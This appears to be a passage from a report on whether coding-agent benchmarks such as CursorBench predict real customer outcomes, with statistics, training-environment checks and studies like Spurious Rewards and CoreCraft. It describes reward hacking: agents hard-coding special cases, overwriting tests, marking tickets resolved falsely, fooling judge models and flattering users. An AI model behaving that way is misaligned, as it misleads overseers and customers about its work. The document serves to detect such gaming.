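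Strong models tend to do well at everything, so almost any benchmark will seem to predict almost any outcome. Thellmann and colleagues used a method that can help check whether a correlation reflects more than this. They tested 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and on tests written locally in Nordic and Baltic countries. After accounting for a model's size and its command of the language, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in results on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but added nothing significant for facts about Sweden. The study compared benchmarks with other benchmarks, but an auditor can repeat the analysis with customers' results in place of the local tests.

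### A gap without any hacking

Suppose engineers spend ten hours on a bug. Writing the repair takes three, and the other seven go to reproducing the fault, asking the customer what happened, reviewing the change and releasing it. An agent that writes the repair in half an hour saves 25% of the total time. If the reviewer needs an extra hour because nobody on the team wrote the code, the saving falls to 15%. The benchmark score is correct and nobody has gamed it, but the benchmark covers only writing the repair, which is less than a third of the work.

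METR's 24-point gap is also a difference in level, whereas benchmark hacking produces gains that don't carry over to real work. If the tests ignore style, acceptance will be lower than the score even when every improvement is real. A gap that widens from version to version would be more suspicious, but there is only weak evidence of one. Even a widening gap could arise without hacking, if models improve faster at passing tests than at following a project's conventions and nobody was targeting the tests.

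An auditor can narrow down the cause by giving the agent the shop's style guide, the customer's earlier messages and one round of review comments, all of which the benchmark left out, and then repeating the blind test. If acceptance rises towards the benchmark score, missing context or feedback explains much of the gap. If reviewers keep finding patches that work only for the tested inputs, such as a special rule for baskets of exactly eleven items, the auditor should recheck the transcripts and the grader.

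A gap between test results and what people accept can mislead a buyer even when the model didn't cheat. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers liked GPT-5's code less. Although nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5 cheated, a company whose engineers review every line would have been wrong to treat the two models as equals.

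## Checking that models with higher scores serve customers better

METR's maintainers judged work by five models, too few to show whether models with higher scores generally do better work. To find out, a tester has to score many models on the benchmark, measure how well each one does with users, and check whether the models with higher scores also do better with users.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

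Suppose the web shop's supplier offers nine models. The supplier runs them all on the 200 bugs and records how many of each model's repairs remain in customers' code a month later. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely the models' order on the benchmark matches their order by repairs kept. The slope of a line fitted to the nine results gives the number of extra repairs customers keep for each extra benchmark point. The two orders can match perfectly while the slope is nearly flat. If scores run from 40% to 70% but the share of repairs kept only runs from 50% to 51%, the shop gains almost nothing by paying for the top model.

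Nine models also leave a lot of uncertainty. Statisticians usually put an interval around a correlation $r$ by transforming it:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For a correlation of 0.7 over nine models, $z$ is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.41. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the benchmark could be almost useless or close to perfect. With 30 models, the interval would still run from 0.45 to 0.85.

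The formula treats every model as an independent case, but long leaderboards have fewer independent cases than rows. Cursor's table for version 4.0 of its benchmark, CursorBench, has 81 rows but only 19 models, most of them listed at several levels of reasoning effort. Two settings of one model share its training and most of its quirks, so a tester who entered all 81 rows into the formula would get a much too narrow interval.

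The result also depends on which models the tester includes. If they range from weak to excellent, almost any sensible test will produce a high correlation. The shop is choosing among a few good models, so the tester should repeat the calculation on those models alone, even though the interval will be wider.

### Why almost every benchmark correlates with usefulness

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at most things, including geography and coding. A geography quiz would therefore probably rank coding agents released over several years in roughly the same order that engineers would. A bug-fixing benchmark is worth using only if it matches the engineers' ranking more closely than the quiz does.

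The tester can check this by removing general ability from the comparison. Let $B$ be the benchmark score, $Y$ the share of repairs kept and $G$ a measure of general ability, such as the average score on unrelated benchmarks. The partial correlation between $B$ and $Y$ is

$$r_{BY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{BY} - r_{BG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BG}^2)(1-r_{YG}^2)}}.$$

If the benchmark correlates with kept repairs at 0.7, and general ability correlates with both at 0.8, the partial correlation between the benchmark and kept repairs, controlling for general ability, is only 0.17. With nine models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so nobody could tell whether the benchmark helps predict kept repairs beyond what general ability already predicts.

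A more practical check is to test whether the benchmark score improves predictions of kept repairs. The tester leaves out all the models from one developer and predicts their kept repairs twice, first from general ability alone and then from general ability and the benchmark score. The tester repeats this for each developer and compares the errors. If adding the score doesn't reduce them, a buyer who already knows a model's general ability can ignore the score.

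But general ability is hard to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines problems with two ways of measuring it. Psychologists use *latent factor models*, which infer a few hidden abilities from correlations among many test scores. When applied to language models, this method tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly tracks the model's size (its number of adjustable parameters). Computer scientists have instead compressed benchmark scores into a few numbers and used those to predict performance on other tasks. This approach ignores measurement error, so some of what it treats as ability is noise in the particular benchmarks.

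Kearns combined the two in what the thesis calls a *structured capabilities model*. An AI model's size helps predict its abilities, and those abilities predict its scores, allowing for error in the second step. Kearns fitted all three approaches to a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, including subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores more accurately than the computer scientists' method on benchmarks unlike those used for fitting.

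Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from model size, and separating out its effect gives estimates that carry over better to new tests. But those tests were also benchmarks. Checking whether the estimates predict results for customers would require replacing those tests with data on which repairs customers kept. It would also require a substitute for parameter count, such as release date or price, because many commercial developers don't publish it.

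Measurement error can also inflate the partial correlation. If $G$ is a rough measure of general ability, the bug-fixing score may appear to add information only because it's a second rough measure of the same ability. Adding unrelated benchmarks to $G$ reduces this problem.

General ability matters less among models of similar strength. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares four recent models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and last on a benchmark of legal work, where it scored 2.5% and Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%. A shop choosing among those four models needs a benchmark that resembles its own work.

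If the shop just wants a decent model, a score that tracks only general ability is enough, unless developers have trained their models for that benchmark.

### The ImageNet re-test

The best-known evidence that models can keep their ranking when their scores fall comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing models on the new pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

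Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* points out that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are poor measures of how well each model performs. The harm from a mistake depends on how the benchmark is used. A developer who follows a misleading ranking wastes its own training run, while a system that is wrongly approved for release reaches customers who had no part in the test.

The order held because the new pictures affected all the models similarly. Targeted training would make the effect uneven if some developers did more of it than others. Suppose two models score 80% and 78% on the old test, and both score 12 points lower on a fresh, harder one. They keep their order, at 68% and 66%. But if five of the first model's points came from training that helps only on the old test, it drops to 63% and falls behind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such uneven training among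 language models, whose developers choose their own training data.

The re-test also compared one set of labelled pictures with another, so it supports generalizing from these tasks to similar ones. Finding out whether customers were better off with the higher-ranked image models requires data from customers.

### Assigning models to users at random

Usage records can mislead when used to compare models, because users choose different models for different tasks. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, recommends Claude Fable 5 for problems where the engineer has no idea what the solution looks like, and his team uses cheaper models for routine work. If other customers do the same, users will reject more of Fable's code because they gave it harder tasks.

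An online experiment avoids this by randomly assigning each user to one of two models, preferably without revealing which. The supplier might then compare how much of the agent's code users keep, how often they repeat a request, or how often they switch to another model halfway through. Because the groups were formed at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the model caused it.

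The experiment has to be large because useful differences are often small. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent cases. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If users keep 40% of one model's changes and 42% of the other's, the formula gives about 9,500 cases per group.

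| Kept with model A | Kept with model B | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 37,800 |
| 40% | 42% | 9,500 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,530 |
| 40% | 60% | 94 |

Requests from the same person aren't independent, since a strict engineer rejects more code from every model. If each user makes $m$ requests and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is $\rho$, the experiment needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many requests as it would if they were independent. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 27,500 requests from nearly 1,400 users, instead of 9,500 requests.

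The web shop can't collect that many, though a popular coding product can. If the shop repairs 200 bugs a year and splits them between two agents, it could reliably detect a difference only if it were about as large as 40% against 60%. So it depends on a supplier's experiments, or on a benchmark that someone else has checked against data from users.

### How online outcomes can mislead

Measures of users' behaviour are closer to the target outcome than a hidden test is, but they are still proxies, and a developer can raise them without improving the work.

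| Outcome | How it can improve without better repairs |
|---|---|
| Share of code kept | The agent makes only small, safe changes, or writes so much that nobody checks it |
| Fewer repeated requests | Users give up on the agent and finish by hand |
| Approving clicks | The agent flatters users or sounds more certain than it should |
| Shorter sessions | The agent stops early and leaves out the difficult part |

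Repeated requests are especially hard to interpret because a satisfied engineer may come back with more work. If a developer trains a model on any of these signals, the model may learn to exploit users' habits just as it can learn to exploit a grader.

Several measures are harder to game than one, particularly if some are taken later. For the discount-code bug, the supplier could check whether the shop reverted the repair within three months, and ask engineers to review a random sample of changes without knowing which model wrote them. A special rule for eleven-item baskets might work for the first week, but it would fail when a customer bought twelve items.

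### CursorBench

Cursor's CursorBench is the main published case of a company checking a coding benchmark against online results. Schmidt's team built it after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor gets the tasks using a tool called Cursor Blame, which traces finished code back to the request that an engineer gave an agent. The request provides a realistic instruction, and the code provides a reference solution. The requests come from Cursor's own engineering team, and many involve its private code. Cursor keeps the instructions short, as engineers do, and uses agents as graders so that different valid solutions can pass. It refreshes the tasks every few months. By March 2026 they were about twice as large as in the first version, in both lines of code and number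 of files.

Anthropic gives two example tasks. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake. When Fable 5 scored unusually well, Schmidt's team suspected cheating and read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks. They concluded that it was finding solutions that earlier models had missed.

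Online, Cursor tracks a set of measures that stand in for success, covering how users interact with the agent and the quality of its output. Jain doesn't name the measures. Cursor looks for several of them to move together and avoids optimising any single one. It also runs controlled experiments on its users.

Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models follows these online measures more closely than public benchmarks do. He presents the evidence in a chart, and the text gives no correlation coefficient or margin of error. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* takes scores for nine models from the chart. With nine models, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.98. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how strong the agreement is, or how much of it would remain after controlling for the models'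 general ability.

CursorBench ranks models differently from SWE-bench. Jain says that models such as Anthropic's small Haiku can match or beat GPT-5 on public benchmarks, while CursorBench gives different scores to models that developers find different. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, trailed Opus 4.8 Max by 19 points on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's strict-harness study. Cursor reports that Composer scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1 and Opus scored 63.8%.

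Composer may suit Cursor's users better than SWE-bench Pro suggests, or it may just suit CursorBench. The order of the models changed in the next major version, CursorBench 4.0, which introduced longer tasks, including investigations and managing jobs. That gives some support to the second explanation. The 3.2 scores below come from a post that Elon Musk shared, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

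| Agent | Version 3 score | Version 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% (3.1) | 27.7% |
| Sonnet 5 Max | 61.2% (3.1) | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 5 Medium | 54.9% (3.1) | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.6 Extra High | 70.8% (3.2) | 41.4% |
| Opus 5 Max | 70.0% (3.2) | 46.6% |

Composer beat Sonnet 5 at all five effort levels on version 3.1 but lost at four of them on version 4.0. Grok 4.6, which Cursor's new owner makes, went from slightly ahead of Opus 5 to five points behind. Some models may do worse on long tasks, so these reversals don't prove that anyone tuned Composer or Grok to the earlier version. But the agreement with online results that Jain reported in March covered an older set of tasks and mostly older models, so Cursor would have to measure it again for the new ones.

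Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 at extra high effort scores 48.6% on the benchmark's current version, 4.1, up from 46.3% on 4.0. The increase comes from changes to the benchmark, not progress by the model. Scores can also change within a version. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) notes that Cursor credits part of Fable 5.2's 4.0 score to improved prompts and a better harness.

### Who controls the test

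Cursor chooses the tasks, runs the harness, holds the data on users and sells a competing model. This conflict of interest has grown since Jain's post. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX, whose AI company makes Grok, bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Anthropic's description of Cursor as an "unusually neutral" judge deserves little weight, especially since it appears on a page promoting the model that had just set CursorBench's record.

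An accident with Grok 4.5 shows why control matters. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that an earlier copy of Cursor's code got into the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, put a notice on the 3.2 leaderboard and said it had removed the data for future models. Keeping the tasks private didn't prevent this, because the leak was from the benchmark's owner to a model it had helped train.

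The way Cursor collects tasks could favour some models too. A request can become a task only after an engineer has used an agent to produce code worth committing. The collection may therefore contain too many jobs that agents could already do, and the reference solutions may resemble the code those agents tend to write. Cursor could check for this by recording which model was used for each task, then scoring each model separately on the tasks it wasn't used for.

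Outsiders can't do these checks. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Cursor doesn't disclose how many tasks CursorBench contains, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Cursor does warn that small differences in scores may mean nothing. Epoch AI copies the CursorBench results it lists from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing doesn't independently confirm them.

Some evidence suggests that Cursor doesn't simply favour its own models. It ranked rivals above Composer 2.5 on version 3.1, and put Fable 5.1 Max 5.5 points ahead of Grok 4.7, which it jointly trained, on version 4.0. A company rigging the ranking would be unlikely to introduce tasks on which its own models did so much worse. Running the benchmark in Cursor's own harness also suits Cursor's customers, since Composer is designed to work with Cursor's agent, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

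Cursor's customers can reasonably treat CursorBench as useful evidence, but it is weaker evidence for other buyers. Cursor's main claim, that the scores follow users' results, would be much stronger if the company published each model's online result with a margin of error or let an independent group analyse the data. Cursor also needs rivals to keep supplying their models, because it can't run experiments with models it no longer offers. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access on 12 November, but temporarily extended it.

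### Markers that improve while patients die

Even a strong correlation across models doesn't show that raising a model's score will help customers. Doctors learned this about *surrogate endpoints*, measurements they use in place of the outcome patients care about because the surrogates are quicker to collect.

Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and doctors in the 1980s prescribed such drugs, reasonably believing they would save lives. To test that belief, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients a drug to check that it reduced their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who had responded to continue the drug or take a placebo.

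Encainide and flecainide improved the marker but more than doubled the death rate. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Patients with fewer extra heartbeats did live longer on average, because a badly damaged heart tends to produce extra beats and is also more likely to fail. The drugs removed the extra beats without repairing the damage, and could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. In the same way, training a model to write special cases for the tests can raise its score while making the shop's code worse.

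### Testing changes instead of levels

A small model of scores makes the problem precise. Write a model's benchmark score as $S = G + B$, where $G$ is the part due to general ability and $B$ is the part due to anything else, such as knowing how the benchmark words its tests. Let the customer's outcome be

$$Y = cG + dB.$$

Here $c$ and $d$ are the effects on customers of one extra point from each source. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and $d = -0.2$, so a point of general ability helps customers and a point from the other source hurts them equally. If $G$ varies among released models with a standard deviation of 10 points and $B$ varies independently with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.92, which a tester would call excellent. A developer who raised $B$ by 10 points would still raise the score by 10 and make the outcome 2 points worse. Comparing released models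 gives little information about $d$ because $B$ has so far varied very little among them.

The stronger test is therefore to change agents deliberately and see whether changes in score predict changes in outcome. Medical statisticians do this by comparing many trials, plotting each treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on patients. For change number $j$ to a coding agent, the equivalent is

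$$\Delta Y_j = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta S_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

$\Delta S_j$ is the change in benchmark score, and $\Delta Y_j$ is the change in the customers' outcome, measured in a randomised experiment. The slope $\beta$ is the change in outcome per benchmark point. The intercept $\alpha$ should be near zero, since changes that don't affect the score should, on average, make customers no better or worse off. The errors $\varepsilon_j$ show how far the outcome of a particular change differs from the one predicted from its score.

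Suppose the web shop's supplier tries five changes (the figures are invented):

| Change to the agent | Score, points | Repairs kept, points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer underlying model | +10 | +2.0 |
| More time per task | +4 | +0.9 |
| Shorter instructions | 0 | +0.1 |
| Code search removed | −5 | −1.1 |
| Practice on bugs like the benchmark's | +8 | 0.0 |

Without the last row, the slope is about 0.2 and the intercept about zero, so a 10-point gain in score goes with 2 more points of kept repairs. At that rate, the practice should have added about 1.6 points, but it added none. The correlation over all five changes is still 0.81, so a tester who looked only at the correlation would miss the failure. The supplier should look at each kind of change separately and shouldn't use the slope from new models and time limits to predict how much practice will help.

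Jain describes a real example of such a change, an experiment in which Cursor removed its agent's *semantic search*, a tool that finds code by meaning, to see how users fared without it. The tool mattered most for answering questions about large collections of code. If Cursor also ran CursorBench with and without the tool, it would have one point for the plot.

Noise in the benchmark makes the estimated slope too shallow. If two versions each attempt 200 tasks and their errors are independent, the difference between scores near 62% has a standard error of about 4.9 points. When the true changes in score have a standard deviation of 5 points, that much noise cuts the estimated slope roughly in half. Running both versions repeatedly on the same tasks reduces the noise, because both scores are then based on the same mix of easy and hard bugs.

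The supplier must also include changes that didn't raise the score. Developers usually ship only changes that raised it, sometimes by luck. If the supplier leaves out the others, the tester can't see any that helped customers without raising the score, and has too narrow a range of scores to estimate the slope well.

This takes far more data than ranking models does. Testing twenty changes, each in an experiment able to detect a two-point difference, would require about 380,000 independent cases. A company with Cursor's traffic might manage that over a year or two of ordinary product changes, and Cursor already tests some of its changes on users. But the agreement Jain has published is between rankings of finished models, so it can't show whether a developer who raises a CursorBench score by ten points will give customers a better agent.

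## Validating a training environment and a benchmark together

A benchmark can't reveal a flaw that it shares with the environment an agent trained in. An agent that learns to exploit the flaw in training also scores higher on the benchmark, without becoming more useful to customers.

Suppose the web shop's supplier trains its agent on 1,000 bugs whose tests check only the example in the bug report. The agent learns to write rules for special cases, such as baskets of exactly eleven items. Its score goes up on held-out tasks from the same environment because they have the same kind of tests. If the benchmark's tests are equally narrow, the benchmark score goes up too.

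The formula for grader errors gives the size of the effect. If the agent's true success rate $p$ stays the same while training raises its false-pass rate from $a$ to $a'$, its score changes by

$$(1-p)(a'-a).$$

If $p$ stays at 50% and the false-pass rate rises from 5% to 25%, the agent's scores on the held-out tasks and the benchmark both rise by 10 points, even though it repairs no more bugs. A benchmark that also tested baskets of twelve and thirty items would show no gain.

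Training environments and benchmarks easily share flaws because they have the same parts. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among staff at Mechanize, which sells environments, the engineer Stephen Yang lists these parts as a prompt, a workspace and a grader. Researchers also use benchmark scores to choose training methods and settings, and developers test hundreds of intermediate versions of a model that they never release. A benchmark can therefore shape a model even when none of its tasks are in the training data.

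### What developers look for when they buy environments

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments or train models. The interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000.

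The quality that interviewees most consistently put first was resistance to reward hacking. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". The arithmetic of training explains why buyers care so much. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. The method then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

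$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the behaviour in attempt $i$ more likely. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly and one passes by overwriting the tests. The cheating attempt gets an $A_i$ of 3.9, and each honest failure gets −0.26. If 12 of the 16 attempts had passed honestly, each pass would have got only 0.58. A rare exploit on a hard task is therefore reinforced much more strongly than an honest pass on an easy one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

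Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty, because the method has nothing to compare when every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But a task can meet that requirement because the model found an exploit in one attempt out of 64, so a buyer has to check how the rare successes happened.

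In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who worked on training Google's Gemini models, describes how agents learn bad behavior from faulty environments. In one example, a customer-support environment rewards the agent when a ticket's status changes from "open" to "resolved", so the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. In another, a simulated sales database returns old records when it is busy. The agent makes sensible decisions from wrong information, loses reward for them, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W advises fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5% of episodes to fail.

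The interviews are good evidence of what buyers ask for, but they don't show how often sellers deliver it. Sellers often can't see how a customer used an environment, so the buyer is usually in the best position to find out what effect the training had.

### An experiment with a control

None of the transfer studies described below ran the full experiment that follows. Its design and the interpretations of its results are inferences from gaps in those studies and from the checks on scores and outcomes described earlier.

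1. Take one starting model and fix the harness, the instructions and the limits on time and money.
2. Train one copy in the environment under test.
3. Train another copy on a control, with the same computing power and the same number of attempts and updates.
4. Repeat both kinds of training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.
5. Test every copy, and the untrained model, on held-out tasks from the environment, on a benchmark with different authors and a different kind of grader, and on a sample of real customer work.
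6. For each test, subtract the control's average score from the average score of the copies trained in the environment.

The choice of control depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out whether a new environment is worth buying, the developer should compare it with more training in the environments it already has. To find out whether correct grading matters, it should compare against training on the same tasks with random rewards. Comparing against the untrained model measures the agent's total improvement but can't identify which part of the training caused it.

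If models judge both the training and the benchmark, choosing them from different companies may not make the two judges independent enough. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If a model judges the training, the outside benchmark should preferably use human graders or programs that test the result.

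For the customer work, the supplier could give both trained agents the same 200 recent jobs from customers who agreed to take part, then have engineers judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. Suppose the engineers accept the environment-trained agent's work but not the control's on 30 jobs, and the control's but not the other's on 14. The gain is 16 jobs, or 8 points. Its standard error is

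$$\frac{\sqrt{30+14-16^2/200}}{200} = 3.3\text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Giving each agent a different set of 200 jobs would raise the standard error to about 5 points if they succeeded about half the time.

More jobs can't make up for too few training runs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on mathematics problems in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed because the model had found answers, mostly empty ones, that fooled the judge. The other five runs used the same method and didn't collapse, so a developer who ran the training once could have seen either result.

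### Reading the results

In this table, "up" means better than the control by more than chance would explain, and "flat" means the margin of error rules out a gain large enough to matter.

| Held-out tasks | Outside benchmark | Customer work | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The training taught something useful, and the benchmark detected it | Use the environment, and repeat the customer test after major changes |
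| Up | Up | Flat | The environment and benchmark share a flaw, or both omit something the job requires | Check both graders and read transcripts, then look for missing parts of the job |
| Up | Flat | Flat | The agent learned this environment's habits or exploits | Repair or replace the environment |
| Up | Flat | Up | The benchmark misses the skill, or has no room left for improvement | Keep the environment and find a better benchmark |

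When performance on customer work stays flat despite gains on both tests, hacking is not the only possible explanation, because writing the repair may be only a small part of the job. The supplier can distinguish between these explanations by writing stricter tests for the benchmark tasks and regrading the same patches. If most of the gain disappears, the graders shared a flaw. If it remains, the supplier should look at the rest of the job.

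A small customer test can easily show little or no gain even when the training helped. If 50 jobs give a gain of 2 points with an interval from −12 to 16, the supplier has learned almost nothing about whether the training helped and needs more jobs before it can use the table. It should also decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the cost of the environment.

If the held-out score stays flat but customer work improves, the supplier should suspect luck or a difference between the two training runs before crediting the environment. A gain caused by the environment should appear again with new seeds and new jobs.

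### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Comparing a trained model with its untrained version can be badly misleading, as experiments on mathematical reasoning showed in 2025. *Spurious Rewards* reports the results of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

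The random-reward control suggests that correct grading added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. The rest came from some effect of training on this model that did not depend on information about which answers were correct. Without the control, a developer might have credited the grader with the entire gain.

The same trick often failed on other models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) therefore urges researchers to check training methods on several model families. Many researchers had relied on Qwen alone. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

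*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each piece of text. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because they push good and bad answers up and down equally often. The paper argues that clipping upsets this balance and strengthens habits the model already had. One of Qwen's habits was reasoning in the style of computer code, and its answers tended to be correct when it reasoned this way.

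*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests contamination as another explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi also report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

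Contamination is a strong explanation for the MATH-500 results, but it may not be the only one. Gupta and Joshi cite later work that found gains on models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The studies used different instructions, settings and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

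The measured gain from training also depends on how the starting score was obtained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format made the untrained Qwen model do much worse, so the starting score probably understated its ability. Part of the gain may have come from practice with the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its untrained version given a few worked examples in the prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

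*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards to measure how well a model can perform without being told which answers are correct. A developer could compare that result with the result of properly graded training. If the two are close, the environment mostly brought out skills the model already had. That might still help customers, but the developer may be able to get the same effect without an expensive grader.

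### CoreCraft: outside gains without a control

Surge AI, which sells environments, published one of the more complete transfer tests in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The paper's environment simulates a customer-support desk for an online seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for working with them. One task might be to check whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement and calculate the new price.

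The researchers randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 held out. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 16 attempts at each training task. A judge model checked each final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share the response met. To pass a held-out task, the model had to meet every criterion.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
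| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.4 |
| BFCL Parallel, making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many programs | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

The outside results are encouraging because other teams built those benchmarks. τ²-Bench Retail is similar to the training environment, since both simulate a shop's support desk, but Toolathlon includes work such as managing servers and marking students' assignments. A trick that worked only on CoreCraft's judge would probably not help there.

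Mehta and colleagues ran each model three times on Toolathlon's 108 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 2.2 points before training and 0.6 after, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 6.8-point gain. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. But repeated runs on the same 108 tasks don't measure how much the gain would vary on other tasks. The researchers also give no margin of error for the other two outside benchmarks.

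Mehta and colleagues trained only one model, GLM 4.6, for a single pass through the tasks, and they trained no control model. After training, GLM 4.6 took an average of 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9. It may have learned to be more persistent, which it could have learned in many environments. Mehta and colleagues credit CoreCraft's realism, variety and expert grading, but they have not tested this by comparing CoreCraft with simpler versions, which they leave to future work.

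The study includes no customer's work. If a control would not have produced the same gains, the result fits both rows in the table of patterns where scores rise on the held-out tasks and the outside benchmark. A real support desk could tell which row applies by giving the trained model and a control the same past tickets and having its staff judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test would be more convincing if a buyer ran it, because Surge AI has an interest in the result.

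### Echoverse: deep and shallow environments

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft tried to find out which properties make an environment worth training in. They built working imitations of applications such as email, banking and holiday bookings for agents that operate a web browser. They call an environment *deep* if an agent can complete every kind of job its tasks require and each job leaves a checkable effect in the database. In a deep booking site, for example, an early choice of dates limits which rooms the agent can reserve later. A *shallow* environment may look as good but offers only short, self-contained tasks.

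The researchers trained one copy of a model on shallow environments and another on deep ones, both built to resemble the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI site Hugging Face. They then tested the copies on the real sites with tasks from WebVoyager, a public benchmark.

| Live site | Before | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

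These results come from samples too small to establish the claim in the paper's introduction that shallow environments are worse than no training. Pandya and colleagues used 37 tasks for Hugging Face and describe both sets as a few dozen tasks. The Allrecipes percentages are consistent with 40 tasks, which would make the drop from 80% to 75% a difference of two tasks. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that 5-point drop is about 9 points.

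The 17-point gain on Hugging Face amounts to about six tasks, with a standard error of about 11 points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, a paired test could be more sensitive. If the deep-trained model solved six tasks that the shallow-trained model failed, and failed none that it solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. With seven tasks gained and one lost, that would rise to 7%. The paper doesn't give these counts. Across the two sites, deep training beat shallow training by an average of 13.5 points, with a standard error of about 7, which is suggestive but just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

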